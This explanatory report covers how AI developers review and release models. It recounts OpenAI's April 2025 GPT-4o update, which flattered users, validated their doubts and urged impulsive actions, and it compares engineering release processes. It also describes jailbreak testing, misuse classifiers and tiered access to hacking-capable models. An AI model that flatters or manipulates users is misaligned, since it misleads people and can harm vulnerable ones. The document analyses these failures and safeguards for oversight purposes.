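On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, and by the next day every ChatGPT user had it. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI later acknowledged that the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Other companies' models had similar problems, and experts told Fortune (2025) that there was no easy fix.

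The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's responses with several reward signals, for qualities like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when tested on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

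OpenAI ran several kinds of checks before the launch:

- Offline evaluations, which put fixed sets of questions to the model, covered maths, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly dealt with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health.
- Expert testers spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some of them thought that its behaviour felt slightly off.
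- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version so that OpenAI could compare their ratings and habits with those of other users. They seemed to like it.

None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although the company's rules for model behaviour discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) points out that Anthropic had built such a test in 2022.

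The A/B test was also a poor check for this fault. OpenAI had trained the model partly on what users liked, then tested whether users liked the model. If people enjoy flattery, it scores well in both training and the test. Only the expert testers were likely to notice the fault, because they were judging whether the answers were good for the user as well as pleasant to read.

Accounts differ on how clearly testers warned about sycophancy. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries of The New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. Either way, OpenAI knew before launch that some of its experts were uneasy.

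OpenAI then had to decide whether a few subjective impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good scores. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the chosen version, which staff called HH, had also made test users more likely to come back each day.

### How the rollback went

Users began complaining right away. OpenAI watched the early data for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt as a stopgap while it prepared the real fix. The old prompt told the model to try to match the user's "vibe", while the new one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery" (Willison, 2025). OpenAI later confirmed that the old wording had not caused the problem.

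The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours, partly because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. According to Fortune, chief executive Sam Altman wrote on Tuesday afternoon that the rollback was complete for free users and would probably reach paying users later that day. By then, the episode had lasted five days from the start of the rollout.

That is fast for a product with 500 million weekly users (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). It was possible because OpenAI still had the previous version and controlled the servers. But the rollback was rework to fix a fault that the public had found. The formal tests had missed it, and the decision-makers had discounted it when their own testers sensed it. With that many users, even a five-day fault reaches a great many people, and a rollback doesn't undo the advice they received.

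It also helped that this fault was obvious. One user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. People post that sort of thing online within hours. Someone being slowly drawn into a delusion by a chatbot is much less likely to complain, and OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

The version that OpenAI restored had problems too. It dated from late March, and Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. In March, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations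 with ChatGPT; nine of them were hospitalised and three died. These cases can't be attributed to the April update, which was in use for only a few days. They suggest that the less conspicuous fault, which the rollback left in place, did more damage. The default model didn't become noticeably less validating until GPT-5, in August.

### The new rules and what followed

OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Hallucination (making things up), deception, unreliability and personality problems could now block a release, even if the evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B test results looked good. OpenAI also added sycophancy tests to the release process, planned an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some models early, and said it would announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

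Under these rules, poor behaviour could affect whether a model was released. OpenAI didn't set a score that a model had to reach, which left room for judgement. That may be the right choice for a quality like flattery, where a fixed score could easily miss what an experienced tester notices. But it also means the promise depends on the company's willingness to disappoint its product team.

For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the training as well as the review, scoring responses for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. On an offline test where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052. Some improvement was likely because OpenAI had trained the model on a similar score. OpenAI also measured sycophancy directly in early A/B tests, which it had not done in the April A/B test, and found it 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common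 among paying users.

Some users found GPT-5 cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and that a linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. So the commercial pressure behind the April decision remained. In the same month, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models.

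OpenAI required alignment tests before internal use of Astra. It now also replays past conversations with a new model before release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes this method.

### When a stage isn't an iteration

The expert testers in April 2025 had relevant evidence before launch but no power to make anyone act on it. A stage of testing or limited access is an iteration only if its results can still change something, which requires both the authority and the time to act on them.

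Before the next stage begins, the company has to notice a fault, diagnose it, make a change and test the result. Suppose a preview lasts 14 days. If the company notices a fault on day 4 and understands it by day 7, it has a week left to make and test a change. That is enough time to rewrite a system prompt or retune a filter, but far too little for a round of post-training like the one in autumn 2025. User reports from the preview therefore can't lead to changes in the model's weights unless the company is prepared to postpone the launch.

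A short preview may still be useful as a review if someone can call off the launch. Otherwise, the company is only collecting data for a later model.

Even a later model may start training too soon to benefit from what an earlier release reveals. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI noticed that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175% more often than before, but this didn't seem alarming. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how staff traced it to an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", a rate nearly 80 times that of other responses. A reward signal meant to encourage a playful style had favoured metaphors with creatures in them. The habit then spread to ordinary answers, helped by OpenAI's practice of training models partly on text from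 earlier models.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. When employees tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, they noticed the goblins immediately, and the company only had time to add an instruction telling the model to avoid them.

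The goblin habit is harmless, but a dangerous habit could go undiagnosed for just as long. OpenAI had about five months between the first clear sign and the release of GPT-5.5, and it spent too much of that time without a diagnosis. A choice of personalities was one of the improvements it had promised after the April rollback in the flattery case, so a remedy for one fault in ChatGPT's manner produced another.

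## How gated, iterative and evolutionary release differ

OpenAI found the cause of the goblin habit too late to fix GPT-5.5, so it could apply the lesson only to later models. How soon a developer can use such a lesson depends largely on where it places reviews and how it plans rounds of redesign. Product engineers distinguish three ways of arranging these, and each has a counterpart in AI model release.

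In a gated release, the developer works in separate steps, with strict reviews between them, and plans few returns to earlier steps. In an iterative release, the developer plans several rounds of building, testing and redesign, and reassesses the risks in each round. In an evolutionary release, the developer delivers early versions to users, decides what to change next based on how they use them, and sets no point at which the product is finished.

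Suppose a new chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines. A developer with a gated process would hope to catch this at a review and hold the chatbot back until it passed. With an iterative process, the developer would list medical advice as a risk early on, build a trial version to investigate it, and redesign the chatbot before going further. With an evolutionary process, the developer would probably hear about the problem from users, some of whom might already have taken the advice.

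### Stage-gate systems

Gated development is usually called stage-gate, a name that comes from Robert Cooper, a management researcher at McMaster University in Canada, who described the system in *Stage-gate systems* (Cooper, 1990). In *The Stage-Gate® Product Innovation System*, Cooper explains that a company divides the work into a predetermined set of stages and puts a gate before each one. He cites studies in which about 75% of US product developers used some form of the system. The system descends from a NASA process of the 1960s.

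*Developing Products on "Internet Time"* (MacCormack, Verganti and Iansiti, 2001) describes a simple gated process with three stages. The team settles the overall concept, then designs the parts, then puts them together and tests the whole. At each gate, managers judge progress, decide whether the project should continue, and agree on what later work will build on. The team stops changing the concept once it passes its gate. This gives designers a stable target, but nobody finds out how the complete product performs until near the end.

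According to *A Comparison of the Integration of Risk Management Principles in Product Development* (Bassler, Oehmen and colleagues, 2011), each gate has a checklist. A project that fails the checklist stays in the same stage until it meets the requirements. The gate before detailed design is especially important because it is the last chance to cancel the project before spending a lot of money on it.

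Software engineers call a very similar sequence the waterfall model. *A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement* (Boehm, 1988) traces it to lessons that engineers had drawn by 1956 from large systems such as SAGE, a US air-defence network. The 1970 version allowed feedback between stages but tried to confine it to neighbouring ones, because reopening work from several stages back is expensive.

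This arrangement works well when the team knows what it has to build. Boehm's examples are compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, and secure operating systems. The arrangement works badly for interactive software. Boehm describes teams that wrote elaborate specifications for user interfaces they barely understood, then wrote large amounts of unusable code to match.

Experts disagree about how well gates deal with risk. Cooper, in *The Stage-Gate Model*, calls his system a "risk-management governance model". Bassler and colleagues object that the waterfall process has no step for identifying risks or estimating their size. Both descriptions seem fair. A gate limits how much a company spends on a bad project, but a checklist only covers the problems somebody thought to include. For example, OpenAI's checklist in April 2025 did not include flattery.

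Cooper also came to find the gates of his time too slow and bureaucratic, and predicted a more fluid process with "fuzzy" gates, where the decision could be conditional and depend on the situation. An AI company uses a fuzzy gate when it gives a model a conditional pass.

### The spiral model

Barry Boehm, an engineer at the US defence contractor TRW, proposed the spiral model as a way round the waterfall's problems. A project repeats the same steps several times, and each round is more detailed and more expensive than the last:

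1. The team sets its objectives, lists the options and notes the constraints.
2. It compares the options and looks for the uncertainties most likely to sink the project.
3. It investigates those uncertainties as cheaply as it can, perhaps with a prototype, a simulation or a survey.
4. It builds the next version of the product or the next level of its design.
5. It reviews the results with everyone concerned, and they decide whether to commit to a plan for the next round.

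The spiral model also has a review at the end of each round. Reviewers decide whether the remaining risks justify another round, rather than whether the team has finished a stage, as in a stage-gate review. They can end the project if, for example, a better commercial product has appeared.

Boehm illustrates the model with a set of programming tools that TRW built for its own staff. The first round took only two person-months. Five people working part-time interviewed developers and studied earlier projects to see whether the company could "significantly increase" productivity at a reasonable cost. They concluded that it could, but ruled out putting everyone on one shared computer because TRW's projects had different security levels.

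The next round took 12 person-months and had the much more specific goal of doubling productivity within five years for $10,000 a person. The team visited other organisations and tested a prototype of the office network. At the end, TRW committed a forthcoming 100-person project to using the tools. Staff from that project then helped write the detailed requirements and changed several of them.

More than 25 projects eventually used at least some of the tools. Every project that fully adopted them was at least 50% more productive than a cost model predicted for older methods. But the team had underestimated the risk of building the tools for Unix, and many projects whose products ran on other operating systems didn't want them. This single case, at Boehm's own company and measured against a forecast, shows that the spiral is workable but is weak evidence that it beats the alternatives.

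Boehm also gave a rule for choosing between processes. The spiral model becomes a waterfall when the main danger is losing control of the budget or schedule and the team is unlikely to get the user interface or performance wrong. It becomes evolutionary development when the main danger is building something users don't want and the team expects no great trouble integrating a large system. The idea that risk and integration should decide the process therefore dates back at least to the spiral model.

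The rule depends on people who can tell which risks are large. Boehm warns that an inexperienced team may work out the easy parts in great detail and leave the hard parts vague, which gives an illusion of progress while the project heads for disaster. AI developers are exposed to this problem because their list of risks will omit any dangerous ability that nobody suspects. Bassler and colleagues add that the spiral needs a lot of management, has no definitive overall plan, and makes it hard to define when a team is ready for another round. Boehm (2000) describes "anchor point milestones", a later addition that gave the spiral some fixed points of its own.

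### Evolutionary delivery

The software consultant Tom Gilb was an early advocate of delivering a product in small, useful pieces. In *10 Evolutionary Project Management (Evo) principles*, Gilb and Gilb tell teams to deliver real results early and frequently, and to choose as the next step whatever would be most valuable to the people concerned at that time. The team therefore can't fix the order of work far ahead.

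Dividing a project this way is harder than it sounds. Gilb points out in *Decomposition of Software Development Projects* that people can easily picture the steps for constructing a system, but often struggle to find steps that each give users something of value. A payroll database with no screens, for instance, is a good construction step, but users can't run payroll with it.

Boehm defines evolutionary development as a series of expanding versions of a working product, where experience in use determines the direction. He thinks it suits users who can't describe what they want but will recognise it when they see it. The public was in roughly that position when chatbots first appeared.

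Boehm's main criticism is that evolutionary development is hard to distinguish from "code-and-fix", the old practice of writing a program first and repairing it afterwards. After enough repairs, the program becomes so tangled that it is very expensive to change. Evolutionary development also assumes that the product will stay flexible, but users can take that flexibility away. In Boehm's example, a team improves some temporary equipment codes, then learns that a committee has just made the old ones a company standard. Something similar happens when customers build software around the behavior of a particular AI model and then ask the developer to keep that version available.

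These methods predate the 1980s. *Iterative and Incremental Development* (2003) traces their history back decades and takes many of its examples from the 1970s.

### The three processes compared

| | Gated | Iterative | Evolutionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Cooper's stage-gate | Boehm's spiral | Gilb's evolutionary delivery |
| Where reviews fall | Between stages | At the end of each round | Around each delivery, often informally |
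| How strict they are | Strict: the project meets the checklist or stays where it is | Moderate: people weigh the remaining risks and commit to the next round | Usually loose: users' reactions carry much of the weight |
| How far work returns | Mostly within the current stage | Across several stages, from concept to testing | From use back to design, though often not to the core of the product |
| How often it returns across stages | Rarely, and usually because something has gone wrong | In every planned round | After every delivery, with no fixed end |
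| When users first see the product | Near the end | Early, as a prototype, if the main risks concern users | Early, as a working product |
| What it handles badly | Changing requirements, and faults that appear only in the complete system | Risks that nobody recognises, and planning the total cost | Integration of separate parts, and harm from early versions |

Few companies use any of these approaches in pure form. In evolutionary prototyping, for example, a team builds a rough prototype early, shows it to customers, and refines it until they accept it. Customers influence the design as they would in evolutionary delivery, but they don't have to depend on the product before it's ready. The team can't know in advance how many prototypes it will need, so the cost and finishing date are hard to predict.

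A company can also design the core of a product first and keep it fairly stable, then let users' requests shape everything around it. Closed AI models tend to end up like this after launch, with a core that has been through gates and outer layers that keep evolving. For instance, Anthropic retuned the safeguards on Fable to block fewer harmless requests, which it could have done without changing the weights.

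### Staged rollouts and "iterative deployment"

A stage of access, including a step in a rollout, counts as an iteration only if the company can still change the model afterwards. If a company gives the same model to 1% of its customers, then 10%, then everyone, and can stop the rollout but not change the model, the release is gated, with small steps.

Software engineers make a similar distinction between staged and evolutionary delivery. In staged delivery, a team plans the whole product in advance and delivers it in parts. In evolutionary delivery, users' response to one part can change the plan for the next. But even specialists don't always distinguish the terms. O'Reilly's *Further Reading*, a book list from the handbook *Rapid Development*, notes that Gilb's own 1988 textbook doesn't.

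OpenAI's term "iterative deployment" adds to the confusion because it describes something closer to evolutionary delivery. It means releasing a succession of models to the public, applying lessons from people's use of each one to later models, and giving society time to adapt. The public gets working versions from the start, and there is no final model. In Boehm's spiral, by contrast, the team tries to resolve its largest risks before it commits to the next round, and for some risks outsiders may see only a prototype.

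Iterative deployment doesn't match evolutionary delivery perfectly. OpenAI reviews its models before releasing them, sometimes strictly, and a new base model is a much bigger change than the small steps Gilb recommends. The choice of word still matters, because "iterative" suggests that the developer has investigated the risks in earlier rounds. But in iterative deployment, part of the investigation takes place after millions of people have the product, as when ChatGPT's users discovered the flattery in GPT-4o.

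### The ten-company study

Cooper, Boehm and Gilb each recommended a way of working, while Darian Unger and Steven Eppinger of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked which ways companies use, and why. Their 2009 comparison came from the same research as *Product development process design* (Unger, 2003), a doctoral thesis that Eppinger supervised.

Unger and Eppinger studied ten companies through interviews and process documents. Some made physical products, such as Ford and the turbine maker Siemens Westinghouse. Others wrote software, such as Microsoft and Aviation Technology Systems. For each company they considered technical risk and three other kinds:

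- Market risk is uncertainty about whether it will suit customers and stand up to competitors.
- Schedule risk is uncertainty about whether the company can finish in time.
- Budget risk is uncertainty about whether it can afford to finish.

They then scored each company's process on reviews and iteration and plotted the two scores against each other. Siemens Westinghouse scored 1 for iteration and 1.5 for review. Low review scores stand for strict and frequent reviews, so this puts the company very close to the pure stage-gate corner of the chart. Software companies generally had more flexible processes than manufacturers. The ten companies also varied more than earlier descriptions of product development had suggested, so a company's scores are more informative than a label such as "stage-gate" or "spiral".

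The type of risk a company faces does not fully explain whether it uses gates or iterates. Technical risk is a reason to use gates, since an engineer who fears that a turbine blade will fail wants firm specifications and careful checks. Market risk is a reason to iterate, since a designer who doesn't know what customers want needs to show them something and change it. But three of the companies don't fit this pattern. Microsoft and Aviation Technology Systems used spiral processes even though they faced mainly technical risk, and Ford used gates even though it faced mainly market risk.

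These cases make more sense if what matters is how easily a company can assemble and test its product. A software company can build a rough version of its whole program, run it, and soon do it again, so it can deal with technical risk by testing early and often. Ford may worry a lot about changing tastes, but it can't build a new car every week to see whether people like it. Physical prototypes and factory tooling take a long time to make, so late changes cost a lot.

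Unger and Eppinger conclude that the ability to integrate or prototype a product causes the difference, and that the division between software and hardware is only its most visible sign. If they are right, a manufacturer that could quickly build realistic prototypes could use looser gates, while a software company that could only test its program inside a working power station would need stricter ones.

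The three awkward cases suggest that technical risk alone doesn't explain the choice of process, but it may still be part of the explanation. Unger found that manufacturers tended to have both greater technical risk and greater difficulty with integration, and he considers both important in choosing a process. Because the two tend to occur together, ten companies are too few to separate their effects.

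The study also can't show that either factor causes companies to choose a particular process. Causation could partly run the other way, since a company with a long-established system of gates has less reason to invest in quick prototypes. And the process a company uses isn't necessarily the best one for it. For example, Ford might have made better cars with more iteration, and Microsoft might have made better software with stricter gates.

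A trial of their advice would be more convincing. Unger's thesis turns the findings into a method for designing a process around a company's risks and its ability to integrate. In a 2011 sequel, he and Eppinger applied the method to a company they call "Printco" and proposed a redesign of its process, but they couldn't yet report the results. So the original study is good evidence about what ten companies did, but it doesn't show whether other companies should copy them or whether the pattern holds for AI models.

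### Early feedback in internet software

MacCormack and colleagues did measure results, but only for internet software in the late 1990s, when both the technology and the market were changing quickly. They approached 39 companies and obtained data on 29 completed projects from 17 of them, including versions of the Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer browsers.

Each project manager reported how much of the final product existed at three points. On average, teams had built 41% when customers first saw a prototype, 61% when they first assembled the parts into a partly working system, and 77% at the first beta, an unfinished version that customers could use. Teams differed widely. One released its beta with 34% of the product built, while another waited until the product was complete.

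Fourteen industry reviewers then rated each product from 1 to 7 against its competitors at launch, with 4 meaning equal quality. They considered features, speed, ease of use and reliability. After seeing the average scores and the rival products that the other reviewers had used for comparison, they rated the products again. The final averages ranged from 3.50 to 5.52.

| What the researchers measured | Share of the variation in quality it explained |
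|---|---|
| How early customers gave feedback, on a prototype and a beta | 35.6% |
| Effort spent on the product's architecture | 15.2% |
| How early the team first assembled the system | 14.8% |
| Team members' experience of several earlier projects | None |
| Customer feedback, architecture, experience and resources together | 54.2% |

Products were better when customers saw them earlier. Teams that got feedback one standard deviation earlier than average had ratings about 0.31 points higher on a seven-point scale. That is about 0.6 standard deviations, since the standard deviation of the ratings was 0.49.

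Customer feedback explained more than twice as much as early assembly did. The researchers think this is because the companies understood their own code fairly well but didn't know what people wanted from a new kind of product. Assembling the system early was useful mainly as a step towards getting it to customers.

The teams needed a modular design to benefit from what they learned. A manager at the search company AltaVista said that engineers prioritized keeping the parts of a program independent, even if this reduced performance somewhat, so that changing one part would not disturb the others. AI developers have less control over this because they can separate a filter from a model but can't divide the model's weights into independent parts.

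One company gave the researchers two projects to compare, one it considered successful and one it considered badly run. The first team had fixed its design early and followed the plan. The second had kept changing direction as competitors launched new features, and looked chaotic to senior managers. Yet the second project produced the better product and used fewer resources for its complexity. By the time the first team delivered almost exactly what it had planned, customers wanted something else.

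This is stronger evidence for early release than anything in the ten-company study, but it has limits. The figures are correlations, and capable teams may be better at both getting early feedback and writing software. Managers estimated how much they had built at each point, which must have been hard to do accurately. The sample contains only completed projects, so it leaves out any team that released an early version and then collapsed. The researchers say the same practices might help in more stable industries, which they didn't study.

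The measure of quality is a bigger problem for AI, because the reviewers judged only whether a product was good for its user and ignored harm to anyone else. A poor browser beta mostly wastes the time of people who agreed to try it, but an early version of a model that can break into computer systems could hurt people who have never used it. Users' reactions can also be a poor guide to their own interests, as they were in OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o.

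### Where AI releases fall on the two scales

AI releases differ too much for a single position on Unger and Eppinger's chart to fit them all. The scores below are rough estimates based on what developers have published. Low scores again mean strict, frequent reviews and few planned returns to earlier work.

A new flagship model belongs fairly near the gated corner, at perhaps 2 for review and 2 or 3 for iteration. GPT-6 Astra had to pass several formal reviews, but OpenAI wrote part of the standard along the way and the final decision depended on judgement, so a review score of 1 would be too low. Developers expect to repeat post-training and adjust safeguards, which raises the iteration score, but they rarely return to pretraining for the same model.

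Frequent updates to a chatbot are much closer to the evolutionary end. A reasonable estimate is 3 for review and 4 for iteration. OpenAI updated GPT-4o every few months and reviewed each update, but the April 2025 review was loose enough that good test scores outweighed expert testers' doubts. The iteration score is below 5 because some returns to earlier work were unplanned repairs, and because the updates mostly changed post-training and left the base model alone.

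An open-weight release is harder to place because its two review ratings are far apart. Publishing the weights is a single, irreversible step, so a careful developer would make the review before it very strict, which rates a 1 for rigidity. But there is only one such review, which might rate a 4 for frequency. The average of 2.5 suggests a moderately flexible process, even though the whole release depends on one decision.

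An open-weight model's iteration score also drops abruptly at publication, from perhaps 3 to 1. The developer can retrain and test the model as often as it likes before then, but cannot change the published version.

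## Widening access in stages

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can instead widen access in stages. Each stage needs to specify who can use the model, which abilities they can use, what safeguards apply, and what the developer must show before opening the next stage. Without that last requirement, access would widen after a waiting period, with no review.

Suppose a company lets 50 hospitals try a medical model with no web access and has its staff read a tenth of the conversations. It could next admit 500 hospitals, turn on web access or read fewer conversations. If it makes all three changes on the same day and complaints rise, it will struggle to tell which change caused the rise.

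### What a stage is for

Companies have at least four reasons to release a model in stages. They may want to learn about harm while the model has few users. They may want to give defenders a head start, so that the people who maintain important software can fix its flaws before attackers get an equally capable model. They may want to keep the model away from people who would misuse it. Or they may not have enough computers to serve everyone.

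Computing capacity shaped the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic gave API customers full access immediately, but planned to include the model in subscriptions only until 22 June and then charge subscribers for usage until it had spare capacity. The schedule had nothing to do with safety, although it looks much like a cautious rollout from outside.

These purposes can conflict. A company needs many kinds of users to learn about harm, but preventing misuse means limiting access to a few trustworthy ones. Giving defenders a head start works best if nearly all of them get access quickly, yet each new account is another that an attacker might steal. A company that hasn't decided what a stage is for will find it hard to tell when that purpose has been met.

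### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI made the best-known early attempt at staged release with GPT-2, a language model it published in four sizes over nine months. The smallest, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), came out in February 2019. Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters followed in May, August and November. Anyone could download each version, so the stages differed mainly in how capable the model was.

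*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the project, explains that the gaps between releases left time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. In August, OpenAI planned to release the largest model "in a few months", but said misuse or a research partner's findings might change the plan.

During GPT-2's staged release, researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's writing, on a scale up to 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The small size of the last increase made OpenAI more inclined to release the largest model. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's text, but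 considered the detector too unreliable to use alone.

OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" by November. That was weak reassurance, because people ran the downloaded models on their own machines, and OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat. Other developers had released larger models since August, so holding back the last version would have prevented little. OpenAI completed the release partly to give other developers a worked example.

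Later developers more often hosted a model on their own servers and widened access in stages, which works only if they can keep the weights secure. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights. Someone leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

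Anthropic staged the release of Claude Mythos Preview mainly to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement of 7 April, names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The partners were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage.

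The model was evidently good at finding software flaws. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to an update that is also part of Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Separately, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Far fewer flaws got through each later step:

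| Open-source flaws of high or critical severity, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Found, by Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Those reports included some flaws that nobody had checked, because certain maintainers asked to receive them directly. If the unchecked findings held up as well as the checked ones, the model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, and maintainers had patched about 2% of those. For flaws of every severity, Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted Anthropic's count of 1,596 flaws reported to 281 projects. Only 97 of those flaws, about 6%, had a patch.

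In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier found these figures suspicious. He disputes that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and objects that Anthropic withheld the details and asked for trust. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before a flaw becomes public, some patches appear without notice, and several overloaded maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Those reasons are plausible, and publishing details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. But Schneier is right that outsiders couldn't check the total. Mozilla's result is easier to trust because Mozilla fixed the flaws in its own product. It fixed 271 in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

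A head start helps only to the extent that defenders use it to fix flaws. Flaws had become easy to find, but the people who could confirm and repair them, many of them volunteers, had too little time. Giving the model to more organisations would help them repair their own software faster, but it would also send more reports to the same volunteers.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including operators of power, water and healthcare systems. Each had to meet security requirements before joining. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need access to the best defensive tools, far more than the roughly 200 partners that had it.

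### What had changed by 9 June

Anthropic had said it would release models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards strong enough to reliably prevent misuse. On 22 May it wrote that no company, including itself, had such safeguards, and on 2 June it repeated that it had not yet developed them. A week later it launched Fable 5 and described the model's safeguards as robust enough for general release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic released a model in Mythos Preview's class to the public less than three months after deciding to restrict Mythos Preview.

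Anthropic gave this evidence for the change:

- New classifiers, which are separate AI systems that watch for misuse, covered hacking, most biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. In tests with no attempt to evade them, they stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks.
- Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for finding faults, without finding a universal jailbreak (one method that defeats the safeguards across many requests).
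- An outside partner tried harmful single requests about hacking, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks. Fable 5 complied with none of them.
- Anthropic began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, so that it could spot attacks spread over many requests.

The UK AI Security Institute, however, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic thinks nobody can rule out such jailbreaks, and aims to make them take enough time and resources that they can be caught before anyone uses them widely.

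This evidence is substantial and of the right kind, because it comes from people trying to break the safeguards, but hardly any of it came from Project Glasswing. Partners used Mythos Preview for the kind of security work that Fable's classifiers block, so their weeks of use revealed little about whether those classifiers would stop a criminal. The stage gave Anthropic time to build safeguards, but Anthropic had to use other tests to show that they worked.

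Fable 5 also arrived 63 days after Glasswing began, so the usual 90-day disclosure period had not run out for any flaw found during the project. Many known flaws were presumably still open, and Anthropic relied on classifiers to keep Fable's users from exploiting them. The general release therefore came too early for defenders, unless the classifiers were as good as Anthropic believed. Existing partners could upgrade to Mythos 5, the same model without the hacking safeguards.

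### Trusted access at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI instead released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards, and relaxed them for people whose identity and work it had checked. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Ordinary users had the standard safeguards, while verified defenders met fewer refusals. A smaller group got a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to refuse less and did not expect to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

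In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a working attack on a published flaw. The ordinary version declines. The version for verified defenders builds the attack and a server to test it on, but won't aim it at a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber also writes the tool for use against a live system.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that in August 2026, days after delaying Astra, OpenAI added two access tiers to its Daybreak programme for defenders. Daybreak Blue removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daybreak Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version with extra training for security research. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reported that on the company's test of advanced hacking requests, Sol completed 1.5% with its filters and 2.0% without them, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the filters made little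 difference because Sol had already been trained to refuse these requests, so OpenAI had to train a separate model to give a select group access to those abilities.

OpenAI has since become stricter about access to its more capable models. According to OpenAI, by late November defenders with Blue access got fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but they needed Red access to get fewer refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Cyber required separate approval even for organisations with Red access.

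Anthropic moved towards a similar system. In August it let business customers scan their code with Mythos 5 through a product that returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access, because a user who can't give the model instructions can't ask it for an attack. In October Anthropic divided direct access into three tiers, which its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes.

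| Tier | Who may apply | What it opens | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Defensive work with fewer refusals, on some models | Identity checks, secure accounts and monitoring |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Authorised attack testing, specialised models and fewer refusals on the newest general ones | Separate approval; more security checks for GPT-6 Cyber |
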